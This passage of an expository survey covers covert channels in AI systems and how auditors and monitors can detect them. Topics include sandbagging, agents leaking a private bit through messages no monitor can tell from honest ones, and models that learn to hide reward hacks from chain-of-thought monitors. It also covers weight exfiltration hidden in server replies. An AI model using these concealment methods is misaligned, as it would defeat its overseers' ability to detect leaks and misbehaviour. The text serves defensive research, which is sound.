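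A more basic objection is that the Receiver may not need to aim for a particular score, so keeping the Sentinel secret wouldn't help. The Receiver could ignore the payload and otherwise answer as well as the visible text allows. If the equal-ability assumption holds, it would then match any equally able Sentinel without knowing which one the Auditor had chosen. This is even easier when the visible text doesn't help with the task. If the warden asks the accomplice what a letter about the weather reveals about the gate, he can say that he has no idea, as an innocent reader would.

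Some models might not be able to ignore the payload so easily. The Receiver that had learned the "employment" and "job" code, for example, did much worse than the Sentinel once paraphrasing had disrupted the code. If such a model ignored its code on purpose, it might produce a large negative gap, which would expose it if the Auditor also treated negative gaps as suspicious. A model that could also do the task honestly could ignore the code without producing such a gap. The claim that sandbagging is harder here therefore seems right for a Receiver that depends heavily on its code, but weak for a capable general-purpose model.

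To underperform only in tests, the Receiver would also have to recognise them, and frontier models are fairly good at this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether 746 transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results don't show whether models would consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

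Training may be the best available countermeasure. In the contest, fine-tuning on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The gap might partly correct for this if an Auditor trained the Sentinel in the same way, because improvements common to both models would cancel out. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals may be harder to restore than their models, which researchers had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

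When the auditing task is the same as the model's normal work, the Auditor can also compare the model's accuracy in the test with its accuracy in everyday use. If a model makes 95% of its loan decisions correctly in everyday use but only 70% in a test with similar applications and summaries, the drop in accuracy needs an explanation, whatever the gap is. But the Auditor has no record of everyday accuracy for questions the model doesn't normally answer, such as an applicant's nationality.

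## Incident reports: what watching messages can certify

A monitor watching an agent at work may be unable to give it test questions, in which case it can only read the agent's messages and observe what happens next. Pandey and colleagues worked out how much an Auditor in this position can establish about whether an agent is leaking private information.

In one hypothetical case, a personal assistant runs on a user's device, reads private files and hands routine tasks to an agent in the cloud. The Auditor sees every message that leaves the device and everything the cloud agent does in response. The Auditor also knows how common each kind of private record is, how an honest assistant would write, which attacks to suspect and the exact probability of every message, so small samples aren't a problem. The Auditor lacks only a trusted record of which private file the assistant had read when it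 wrote each message. There is usually a good reason for this, since telling the Auditor what was in the file would itself disclose private information.

### Two agents with the same statistics

Suppose an agent reads incident reports and tells a receiving program which of 16 equally likely routes to use for each one. Each report also contains a private yes-or-no fact unrelated to the route, such as whether someone has a particular medical diagnosis, and both answers are equally likely. Each message consists of the route and one spare bit.

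An honest agent sets the spare bit at random. A leaking agent sets it to 1 if the private fact is true and 0 if it is false. Both always name the correct route. The table gives the share of reports that fall into each combination.

| | Spare bit 0 | Spare bit 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fact false | Honest 25%, leaking 50% | Honest 25%, leaking 0% | 50% |
| Private fact true | Honest 25%, leaking 0% | Honest 25%, leaking 50% | 50% |
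| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The Auditor sees only the bottom row, which is the same for both agents. But the honest agent's messages reveal only 4 bits about the report, just enough to name one of 16 equally likely routes. The leaking agent's messages reveal 5 bits, because anyone who knows the code can also read the private fact.

Watching the receiving program doesn't help, because its actions depend only on the messages. If the two agents' messages have the same probabilities, so do the program's actions. Suppose the spare bit decides which of two technicians handles the incident. With the leaking agent, one technician gets every report in which the private fact is true and the other gets none of them, but each still gets half of all reports. Even an Auditor who knew the correct route for every report would see no difference, because both agents route perfectly.

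### A range of possible leakage

The example illustrates a general result. If an agent's messages have the same probabilities as an honest agent's, the amount they reveal about the private records can still be anything from zero to some maximum *G*:

0 ≤ *I*(record; message) ≤ *G*

Here *I* is the mutual information, the average number of bits a message reveals about the record behind it. To find *G*, one takes the way of pairing records with messages that reveals the most, among all those that keep the probabilities of the records and of the messages the same.

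Suppose the private fact is again equally likely to be true or false, and the agent has only two possible messages, which it sends two-thirds and one-third of the time. The messages can't match the fact perfectly because the proportions differ. The agent reveals the most if it sends the rarer message only when the fact is true. A reader then knows the fact for certain a third of the time, and the rest of the time the odds are three to one that it is false. This reveals 0.459 bits on average. An Auditor who knows only how often each message is sent can't tell whether the messages reveal 0.459 bits, nothing, or something in between.

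The maximum can grow faster than the number of messages. Two independent rounds of this kind allow up to 1.394 bits, about three times as much as one round, if the agent knows both facts before it writes anything. If it learns the second fact only after sending the first message, the maximum is 1.099 bits.

The range narrows to a single value only if there is just one possible record or one possible message. An Auditor who knows the correct routes can narrow it. In the incident example, the message statistics alone allow anything from 0 to 5 bits, and adding the correct routes leaves 4 to 5 bits. Pandey and colleagues prove that this narrower range becomes a single value if and only if each route determines either the rest of the private record or the message. In the first case there is nothing more to leak, and in the second the message can't carry anything beyond the route. A strict format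 with one permitted message per route would ensure the second case, but ordinary prose allows many messages for the same route.

Examining all the messages together can rule out some leaks, as with the data packets that all carried odd numbers. If all the reports concerned the same person, the leaking agent would send the same spare bit every time, while an honest agent would produce ten identical bits in a row only about once in 512 attempts. But if the private fact varies independently from one report to the next, the Auditor learns no more from a million messages than from one.

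### A private bit in 8,192 messages

Pandey and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and 64 invented incident records. Each record had one of 16 routes and some administrative details. They derived the private bit from those details. A simple program read the route from each message.

A decoder that knew the code recovered the private bit from the leaking agent's messages in all 8,192 test rounds. The same decoder was right 49.9% of the time on the honest agent's messages. The leaking agent routed 98.60% of incidents correctly and the honest agent 98.90%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two agents' routing decisions differed from each other no more than two batches of the honest agent's own decisions did.

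A follow-up analysis used a quieter leaking agent that left the message statistics almost unchanged. The agent revealed the private bit in 97.72% of rounds and routed 98.95% of incidents correctly. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for telling the leaking agents from the honest one (0.5 is chance).

| Monitor | Messages per judgement | Leaking agent | Quieter leaking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
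| Patterns of characters | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How improbable the text is | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Informed about how the original leaking agent worked | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Informed about how the original leaking agent worked | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Given the code and the true private bits | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three generic monitors were useless. The informed monitor did better, scoring 0.645 on single messages, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.671 for any monitor that doesn't know the private bit. The total variation distance between the two agents' messages was only about 0.19, so even the best monitor without that bit would be correct about 59% of the time.

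The informed monitor had much more evidence with 16 messages. At its chosen threshold, it caught 36 of 64 leaking groups and raised one false alarm among 64 honest groups. If those rates held and 1 group in 100 were leaking, about 27% of its alarms would be correct, although one false alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. Against the quieter agent, the monitor was not clearly better than chance even with 16 messages.

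The honest agent also mentioned the administrative details in 18.8% of its messages, although it was instructed not to. So even if an Auditor could prove that an agent was behaving exactly like the honest one, this would not show that the agent was protecting private information.

The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, and the two values of the private bit were equally likely by design. The leak also required control of the software around the model, so the results are not evidence that a model would leak information this way on its own.

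### Why actions help one Auditor and not the other

The steganographic gap is supposed to reveal hidden information through its effect on actions, even when the messages look innocent. The apparent conflict with the finding that watching actions adds nothing comes from a difference between two Auditors. Pandey and colleagues' Auditor only watches whatever action happens to follow a message, while Anwar and colleagues' Auditor replays each message to a Receiver and a Sentinel, asks both a question and marks their answers against the truth.

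Suppose an Auditor replays the incident messages to a Receiver that knows the code, and asks it for the private fact. The Receiver will answer "true" half the time, whichever agent wrote the messages. Its answers will always be right for the leaking agent's messages and right half the time for the honest agent's, but only someone who knows the facts can see this difference.

An Auditor who knows the private fact behind just one message can already do better than chance. If the spare bit doesn't match the fact, the agent must be honest. If it does match, the agent is more likely to be leaking. When the two agents are equally likely, an Auditor who follows this rule is always right about the leaking agent and right half the time about the honest one:

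accuracy = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

With *n* independent messages and their private facts, the accuracy rises to 1 − 1/2^(*n*+1), which is about 99.95% for ten messages. Without the facts it stays at 50%.

As with the watermark, the gap depends on the auditing task. If the task is to name the route, the gap is zero. If the task is to name the private fact, the leaking agent's messages raise the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 100%, while a Sentinel that doesn't know the code stays at 50%, so the gap is 50 points.

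However, a Sentinel could easily guess a code this simple, and the gap would then not show the leak, just as it did not show the tone of the loan summaries. An Auditor worried about privacy should therefore look at the Receiver's usable information about the private fact as well as the gap.

The gap is more useful when the Sender and Receiver share a secret key. Pandey and colleagues prove that the messages can then appear unrelated to the private facts, even to an Auditor who knows the fact behind every message. A Receiver with the key could still answer correctly when a Sentinel without it could not. This comparison assumes that the Auditor can replay the messages to the real Receiver, with its key, and that the Receiver answers as well as it can.

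Developers can get the missing answers without risking anyone's privacy by testing agents on invented records. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in groups of AI agents, gives each scenario a store of sensitive data, a list of what the agents may disclose, and labels for scoring. It covers the agents' final outputs, their shared memory and the messages they send each other. Its detectors search for planted markers, extract particular fields and ask a language model to judge the text. They would probably miss a code like the spare bit, which never states the private fact in words, but the benchmark's labels could help a different detector find it.

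Another option is to change one private fact, like the nationality on a loan application, and run the agent again. *CascadeLedger* (2026) describes a test of this kind for systems that choose which of several language models to call. The test changes one hidden item, such as the correct answer, and keeps everything the system is supposed to see the same, including the random seed. If the system acts differently before that item has been revealed, it must already have had access to the item, even if its log doesn't mention this.

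In the incident example, changing the private fact would always flip the leaking agent's spare bit and never affect the honest agent's. The result would be less clear for a real language model that reads the whole report, because even an irrelevant change to its input can alter its wording, so the Auditor would have to compare many pairs of runs. The test also assumes the agent behaves the same way on invented records as on real ones.

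### What a monitor cannot tell apart

The Auditor in the incident example can distinguish every possible message, but most monitors can't. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes a monitor by grouping the outputs it can't tell apart into classes. For example, a monitor that distinguishes outputs only by meaning puts a sentence and its perfect paraphrase in the same class. Whatever the monitor computes from an output, including whether to raise an alarm, can depend only on the output's class.

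Mahran illustrates this with worked solutions to a problem. The reasoning is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. A monitor that reads only the final answer sorts them into 10 classes, each containing one valid and one flawed solution.

A Sender could hide a bit from this monitor by giving valid reasoning for a 1 and flawed reasoning for a 0, without changing the final answer. The solution would be in the same class either way, so the monitor could never detect the code.

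Now suppose the Sender swaps two answers, writing 8 wherever it would have written 3 and vice versa. If each makes up 10% of the answers, the swap doesn't change their shares, so the monitor can't detect it. But if the correct answer is 3 in 15% of a new set of problems and 8 in 5%, the swap reverses those shares. The total variation distance is then 0.1, so a monitor that sees one solution can judge whether the Sender is swapping answers correctly up to 55% of the time, and more reliably if it sees many.

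Mahran proves the general rule for monitors that judge one output at a time. For a given mix of outputs, a monitor cannot detect an encoding if and only if the encoding leaves the frequency of every class unchanged. This is the classical idea of indistinguishability, applied to classes instead of individual messages. The monitor cannot detect the encoding for any mix if and only if the encoding never moves an output from one class to another. An Auditor who varies the test problems may therefore detect the swap, but detecting the code in the reasoning requires a monitor that makes finer distinctions.

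The leaking agent's spare bit is more like the swap, because the frequencies of all 32 possible messages stay the same. Changing the mix of reports could help the Auditor detect the leak, but reading the messages more closely would not. If the Auditor could make the private fact true in 80% of test reports, the leaking agent would set the spare bit to 1 in 80% of its messages, while the honest agent would still do so in 50%. The Auditor wouldn't need to know which report led to which message.

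In this account, a monitor either can or cannot tell two outputs apart, but real monitors are often uncertain and may give different verdicts on the same text. The account also shows only that an undetectable encoding exists, not that a model could find and use one.

### When a second monitor helps

A second monitor that reads only the final answer would add nothing to the first, however accurate it was. A monitor that checks only whether the reasoning is valid has just two classes, but it separates the two solutions in each of the first monitor's ten classes, so together the two monitors distinguish all 20 solutions. Mahran shows that adding a monitor lets the group distinguish more if and only if the new monitor separates at least one pair of outputs that none of the others can. A fairly crude monitor that checks something new can therefore be more useful than a sophisticated one that repeats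 an existing check.

The monitors will notice the leak only if they compare their readings case by case, matching each private fact to its message. In the incident example, if one monitor counted only how often the fact is true and another only how often the spare bit is 1, both would get 50% for either agent.

Studies of language models as judges suggest that in practice additional monitors often add little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth only about 2.18 independent votes, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all have been wrong. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then *n* judges are worth about:

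*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding similar judges can't raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations between 13 judges' scores of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which would limit a panel of any size to about 2.0 effective votes on the first two and 1.4 on the third.

These judges were grading answers, not looking for hidden information, and the formula measures something slightly different from Mahran's criterion. Using several monitors that detect the same things can still help, because averaging their judgments reduces random mistakes, but it cannot reveal a difference that none of them can detect.

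### Checking one source against another

An Auditor may have several sources of information about what a model did, such as its reasoning trace, its final answer and a system log. The model may control one of these sources and use it to mislead the Auditor. Mahran shows how much the model can then hide from an Auditor who accepts the readings from these sources only if some possible situation would produce all of them.

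Suppose a model has produced a flawed solution with the answer 7 and then describes it to the Auditor, who can't see the solution. There are 19 false descriptions it could give. The number that the Auditor would accept depends on the independent sources available:

| Independent sources | False descriptions the Auditor would accept |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| A log of the final answer | 1 |
| Two logs of the final answer | 1 |
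| A check of whether the reasoning is valid | 9 |
| A log of the final answer and a check of the reasoning | 0 |

If the log records only the answer, the model's report can still falsely state that the reasoning was valid, because the log would be the same either way, but a false report that the answer was 8 would contradict the log. In general, the model's report can pass off one situation as another if and only if the model's own source would distinguish the two and no independent source would.

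This result depends on the Auditor comparing the sources, and on the independent ones staying accurate whatever the model does. A model's reasoning trace and final answer don't meet the second condition, because the model writes both. Asking the model to explain itself further in the same text doesn't add an independent source, but a log it can't edit does. A probe of its internal activations also adds one, to the extent that the model can't influence the probe's readings.

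Checking a trace against an answer can still be useful, because it may be hard to change one without affecting the other. Mahran discusses an experiment in which Chloe Li, Phuong and Siegel told models to underperform on purpose while a monitor checked their answers against their reasoning. Of the successful attempts to underperform, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they knew and were trying to hide the underperformance. Most of these models also became worse at underperforming when they tried to hide it. Mahran suggests that altering the trace may have changed the answers too, while the experimenters explain that the goals of underperforming and hiding it interfered with each other.

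## Monitors of reasoning traces: sources of error and training to reduce them

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace can reach the wrong verdict because the trace contains too little information or because the monitor misinterprets it. These errors need different remedies, since even a perfect monitor can't find information that the trace doesn't contain. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) separate the two causes mathematically and then train models to write traces that are easier to monitor.

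### How much a trace can reveal

Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the trace, *O* the model's output and *Y* the property the monitor looks for. For example, *O* might be a program, and *Y* might be whether the program passes its tests only because the model copied the expected answers into it. Such copying is a form of reward hacking ("hacking" for short), which means earning a reward without doing the task. Anwar and colleagues assume that *Y* depends only on the prompt and the output, so their analysis may not cover properties of the model itself, such as whether it suspects it is being tested.

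Imagine two ideal monitors that know all the relevant probabilities. One sees only the prompt, and the other also sees the trace. The second monitor's advantage in accuracy, δ, has these limits:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the conditional mutual information, the average amount (here in nats) that the trace reveals about *Y* beyond what the prompt reveals. If it is zero, no monitor can gain anything by reading the trace. If it is 0.01 nats, reading the trace can raise accuracy by at most 14 percentage points. (The true limit is half that, because a difference in accuracy can't exceed the total variation distance.)

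High accuracy takes much more information than moderate accuracy. If hacking and honest work are equally likely given the prompt, a monitor needs at least 0.12 bits from the trace to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

Meeting these minimum requirements doesn't guarantee success. When the east gate was open nine nights in ten, the prisoner's signal still carried about 0.1 bits but didn't improve his answers.

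The information also has to be about the right thing. Anwar and colleagues split what the trace reveals about the output into two parts:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*)

The first part concerns the property the monitor checks for, and the second covers everything else. A trace might show which variables a program will use but not whether it copies the test answers. So when a model needs its trace for a hard task, the total on the left must be positive, but the first part can still be zero.

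Information missing from the trace may still be present in the model's activations. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small models to rely on hints in their prompts and compared ways of detecting this. A probe of the models' activations as they gave the answer was the most consistent method, and it worked even for models that wrote no trace. Monitors that read traces could match it on maths problems, where a hinted answer often didn't follow from the written working.

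### Two ways to misread a trace

Anwar and colleagues treat a real monitor as first predicting from the trace what the model will do, then judging whether that would count as misbehaviour. They call the error in the prediction the information gap and the error in the judgement the elicitation error, and measure both with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the monitor's probabilities and the correct ones. The monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

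The name "information gap" is a little misleading, because both errors come from the monitor. Suppose a model hacks half of its programming tasks, and each time it does, one sentence in the trace reveals the hack. That sentence is equally likely to be in the first or second half of the trace. The full trace therefore shows whether the model hacked, so an ideal monitor is always right.

A second monitor reads only the first half of each trace. It finds the sentence in a quarter of all traces. In the rest, the odds are two to one that the model is honest, so the monitor's best guess is "honest". It is right 75% of the time and misses half of the hacks. The full trace contains 1 bit of information about hacking, and this monitor extracts about 0.31 bits. If it can recognise a hacked program perfectly, its entire shortfall is an information gap of 0.69 bits, or 0.48 nats. For that gap, the formula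 allows a loss of up to 98 percentage points, but the actual loss is 25, so the formula is a poor guide to how well a particular monitor will do.

Suppose the model leaves the sentence out of half the traces in which it hacks. A monitor that reads everything is again right 75% of the time, but no improvement to the monitor can raise that figure. An auditor who saw only the 75% accuracy couldn't distinguish the two cases. A third monitor might read the whole trace correctly but treat one kind of copying, a fifth of the hacks, as legitimate. It would be right 90% of the time, and its shortfall would be entirely elicitation error.

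Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models are bad at encoding their reasoning. If a model did encode its reasoning, the information gap could become the larger problem. Using a copy of the model as the monitor would close that gap, since in this framework a model perfectly predicts its own behaviour from its own trace, but the copy would still have to report honestly what it found.

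Unlike an ideal monitor, a real monitor that can see the output often still benefits from seeing the trace, because the trace may contain a plain statement of what the monitor would otherwise have to infer from a long program. The trace can therefore provide more usable information than the output, even though it contains less information in total.

### Five rewards compared

Since *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) depends on how the model writes, training can change it. Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with a loophole. In the Python task, the model could see two of the three tests its program had to pass and earned the task reward for passing those two. In the maths task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language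 Lean, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a trivial one. They compared five rewards:

- **Task.** The model passes the flawed check.
- **Task and approval.** It also earns a reward when a monitor reading its trace judges it honest.
- **Task, approval and correct verdict.** A further reward depends on whether the monitor's verdict is right, favourable or not.
- **Task, approval and informative trace.** A further reward depends on how much the trace helps to predict the model's own output.
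- **True result.** The model earns a reward only for really doing the task.

To calculate the reward for an informative trace, the researchers have the model attempt each prompt 16 times. They take the logarithm of an output's probability given its own trace, and subtract the logarithm of its average probability across all 16 traces. If an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own trace and 0.2 on average, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. They then divide this difference by the output's length. They can do all of this without knowing which outputs are hacks.

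Each cell of the table gives the monitor's accuracy, the share of outputs that were hacks and the share that were really correct.

| Reward | Python | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 92% / 96% / 3% | 32% / 99% / 1% | 16% / 85% / 14% |
| Task and approval | 28% / 72% / 25% | 6% / 97% / 1% | 1% / 98% / 1% |
| Task, approval and correct verdict | 94% / 5% / 79% | 94% / 1% / 26% | 81% / 6% / 32% |
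| Task, approval and informative trace | 89% / 12% / 71% | 94% / 1% / 19% | 51% / 26% / 23% |
| True result | 92% / 7% / 78% | 90% / 3% / 24% | 79% / 7% / 34% |

Rewarding informative traces produced a share of correct outputs 5 to 11 percentage points lower than rewarding the true result, though a developer who could measure the true result wouldn't need the flawed check. Compared with using the task reward alone, rewarding informative traces produced large gains on Python and maths and a smaller gain on Lean.

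The monitor was less accurate than one that always answered "honest" would have been. On the maths task with informative traces, about 1% of outputs were hacks, so always answering "honest" would have been right 99% of the time, while the monitor was right 94% of the time. On Lean, the figures were 74% and 51%. The clearest benefit was that the models hacked less, and these figures don't establish that the monitor would have caught the remaining hacks.

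### When a reward teaches concealment

The second row of the table shows the danger of training a model to satisfy a monitor. On the Python task, the model hacked less for about the first 400 training steps. It then learned to write traces that looked honest and went back to hacking. A developer who stopped watching after 400 steps might have concluded that the training worked.

The rewards for the Python task help to explain this. Passing the two visible tests earns 1 point. The monitor's approval earns 1 point and its disapproval costs 1, and a correct verdict earns 1 point while a wrong one costs 1. If the monitor takes every trace at face value, the totals are:

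| What the model does | Task | Task and approval | Task, approval and correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hacks and admits it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hacks and conceals it | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If a model is rewarded only for the monitor's approval, a concealed hack earns as much as an honest solution and more than an honest failure, so concealment is the better strategy whenever the problem is too hard to solve honestly. Adding a reward for when the monitor's verdict is correct makes even an honest failure earn more than a hack, but the developer has to know which outputs are hacks to give this reward.

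A model can also learn to write misleading traces without pressure from a monitor. Training on the task reward alone reduced the monitor's accuracy to 32% on maths and 16% on Lean. The traces read like genuine attempts, with correct intermediate steps, but the outputs exploited the loophole. On the Python task, however, the model hacked openly. The task reward doesn't favour concealment, but it doesn't keep the trace consistent with the output either. So a developer who never trains against traces avoids one cause of concealment, but can't assume that the traces will stay informative.

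Penalising particular words can have a similar effect. Skaf and colleagues found that their models replaced the penalised words. Training a model on documents about monitoring can also have this effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues, who had trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents about a customer-support model. The documents taught it to conceal product defects and then described a monitor that would have it shut down for reasoning about concealment. They included no examples of disguised reasoning. The trained model denied defects in 56% of the relevant conversations, up from 1%, and a monitor reading its traces recognised only 40% of the denials.

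### Repairing traces without a monitor

*Monitorability Is Trainable* applies the reward for informative traces in a separate stage of training, with no task reward and no feedback from a monitor, so the model gets no signal about how to satisfy a particular monitor. Anwar and colleagues cap the reward to focus training on the least informative traces. Once a trace is in the most informative quarter, making it more informative doesn't increase its reward.

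The earlier version of this reward used the model itself to estimate how well a trace predicts the output, so a private code that only the model can decode would score as well as plain English. When Anwar and colleagues also rewarded a small model for misleading a monitor about simple equations, one of five runs ended in heavily encoded traces. These traces had the highest estimated mutual information of all, although the model could no longer solve the equations well. A different model could score the traces instead, much as a Sentinel does when measuring the steganographic gap, but Anwar and colleagues did not test this.

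The later method adds a constraint on how much training may change the outputs that follow a given trace. Giving an old phrase a new private meaning would change those outputs, so the constraint penalises new codes. It wouldn't penalise a code that the model already used before this stage, because it compares the outputs with those of the starting model.

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three damaged models. One was a Qwen model that had learned to hack the Python task while hiding this from a monitor. Training reduced hacks from 86% of outputs to 27% and raised correct programs from 11% to 49%. The monitor caught 37% of the remaining hacks, up from 1% before training, and falsely flagged 4% of other outputs. Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all outputs to about 17%, mainly because the model hacked less. Without the constraint, the monitor caught 55% of hacks, but it falsely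 flagged 20% of other outputs and only 21% of programs were correct. Rewarding the model only for writing longer traces raised detection to just 4%.

The customer-support model's denials of defects fell to 25%, and the monitor recognised 93% of them. That is a considerable improvement, but the original model had hardly ever denied a defect.

The third model, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to write shorter traces, which lowered its combined score for coverage and legibility from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. Training recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Accuracy on these questions had dropped from 50.4% to 44.3% with the shorter traces, and training raised it to 46.6%. Without the constraint, accuracy fell to 27.4%.

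Training that makes traces more informative might also make a model better at controlling what it writes, which could later help it conceal things. Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in this control on the science questions after accounting for the length of the traces. They caution that further training, or a model trying to evade monitoring, might still undo the gains.

### Teaching a model to mention what influenced it

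In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain how particular parts of a prompt affected their answers. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in an added influence, such as new evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly or an incentive to deceive. They then trained three models in three ways. In the first, the model learned from traces that a copy of itself wrote when instructed to describe the influence. In the second, the model wrote its own traces, and a similarly instructed copy gave feedback on each word. The third used reinforcement learning with a separate model as judge.

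The improvement is hard to measure because a model might have given a suggested answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 80% of the time when the prompt includes the suggestion and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The suggestion then causes at least half of the matching answers in the first case, but not necessarily the rest. If the monitor flags 60% of the matching answers as influenced, it might be detecting all of the answers the suggestion caused, or only 20% of them. Fu and colleagues therefore calculate one score from the highest possible detection rate and another from the lowest. Both scores also penalise false alarms.

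Three models, three training methods and three monitors gave 27 comparisons. The higher score improved in all 27 and the lower score in 26, but by very different amounts. Mistral Small 3.2, trained with reinforcement learning, went from 46 to 76 out of 100 on the higher score with one monitor, while a Qwen model improved by only 0.01 with another. None of the three monitors was the judge used in training, so the models had not merely learned to satisfy that judge. The main results don't measure the effect on task accuracy.

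One test prompt asked how to market a privacy app that secretly collected its users' data, and warned that downloads might fall if the description didn't emphasise privacy. The untrained model's trace rejected deception, but its answer promoted privacy anyway. The trained models gave similar answers, and their traces gave downloads as the reason.

This is more useful to a monitor, but the reinforcement-learning reward can favor open deception over honesty. The model earns 4 points for behaving as the added influence encourages and saying so in its trace, loses 2 for doing only one of these, and gets 0 for doing neither. When the influence is an incentive to deceive, a model therefore earns 4 points if it deceives and says so in its trace, but none if it ignores the incentive and answers honestly. A developer might add a penalty for deception, but if the penalty depended on what the trace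 admitted, the model would again have a reason to conceal its deception. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the gains persist when a model is trying to hide its reasoning.

### Writing with a weaker partner

West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, try to keep a strong model's reasoning easy to follow by having it write solutions together with a weaker model. A coin toss at each new word determines which model continues. Only the strong model is trained, and it learns from solutions that reach the right answer. If it writes something the weaker model can't continue sensibly, the solution is likely to fail.

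West and colleagues tested this on primary-school maths problems with versions of Llama 2. The stronger version solved 39% of the problems and the weaker one 24%. Only the stronger version used a special notation for calculations, and within 20 training updates its use of the notation fell from 99% to zero. When its partner worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, it also switched from English to that language. It remained more accurate than the weaker model when working alone.

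Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the method to competition maths with a more recent model, Qwen3-4B. The partner was a frozen copy of the model from before training. The tandem-trained model did about as well alone as one trained in the ordinary way. When each model alternated with the partner after every step of a solution, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score and the ordinary one kept 94.3%. The tandem-trained model's traces were also slightly easier for the partner to predict on average, though not on the AIME competition problems.

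Jiao and colleagues point out that a successful handover doesn't prove that the partner understood what came before, because it might have corrected mistakes or solved part of the problem independently. Hidden messages add two further limits. The partner started out as the same model, so it may read conventions that a human or a different monitor couldn't. As with the paraphrase test, a payload with some purpose other than the task could also go unaffected.

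## An inference server: limiting how much can be hidden

Hidden information uses some of a message's capacity, even when no monitor can recognise the code. Lampson's fallback was to limit that capacity, and developers can now calculate such a limit for some language model outputs.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit how much an inference server can hide in its output. An inference server runs a model and sends the model's replies to users. It holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An attacker who controlled the server could hide the weights piece by piece in ordinary-looking replies, and an accomplice with a user account could collect them. The Sender here is the server's software, not the model.

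### Recomputing a reply

To write a token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program then chooses one at random, favouring those with higher scores. One common method adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total. A formula generates the random numbers from a single value, the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them.

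Perfectly secure steganography depends on this randomness, which lets the payload influence the choice of tokens without changing their probabilities. But if a trusted system fixes the seed in advance, there is only one correct reply, and a reply that is merely plausible no longer passes. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted system records every prompt, reply and seed.
2. A separate verification server, which the attacker doesn't control, picks some of the recorded replies at random.
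3. It runs the approved model on the prompt and reply together, which gives the scores at every position in one pass.
4. It uses the seed to work out which token the sampling program should have chosen at each position, and compares this with the token the user received.

Checking a reply this way is typically three to five times as efficient as writing it, and the verification server doesn't have to check every reply. If 1% of replies carry a payload, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

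The recomputed tokens don't always match, even when nobody has interfered. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many users the server is handling. This matters only when two tokens are almost tied. In the companion paper *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that the rest usually had only two or three candidates. Because the verification server has to tolerate some mismatches, an attacker can hide bits in the choice between nearly tied tokens.

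Better engineering could remove most of this room to hide information. If both servers used identical hardware and software, and their programs were designed to give the same result under any load, the verification server could require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tolerance to remain necessary in practice, because many deployments mix several kinds of hardware and software.

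Recomputation shows that the approved model wrote the text, but not that the model hid nothing in it. If the model had learned a code, like those in the loan summaries, the trusted copy would reproduce the coded text, and the text would pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case.

### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues define the attacker's task as a game, with the verification server as the warden:

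1. The game generates *n* random bits, which stand for the weights, and a seed.
2. The attacker's software on the server sees both and writes a reply.
3. The warden checks the reply against the seed. If he rejects it, the attacker loses.
4. The accomplice reads the reply and tries to name all *n* bits. In the version that favours the attacker, the accomplice also knows the seed.

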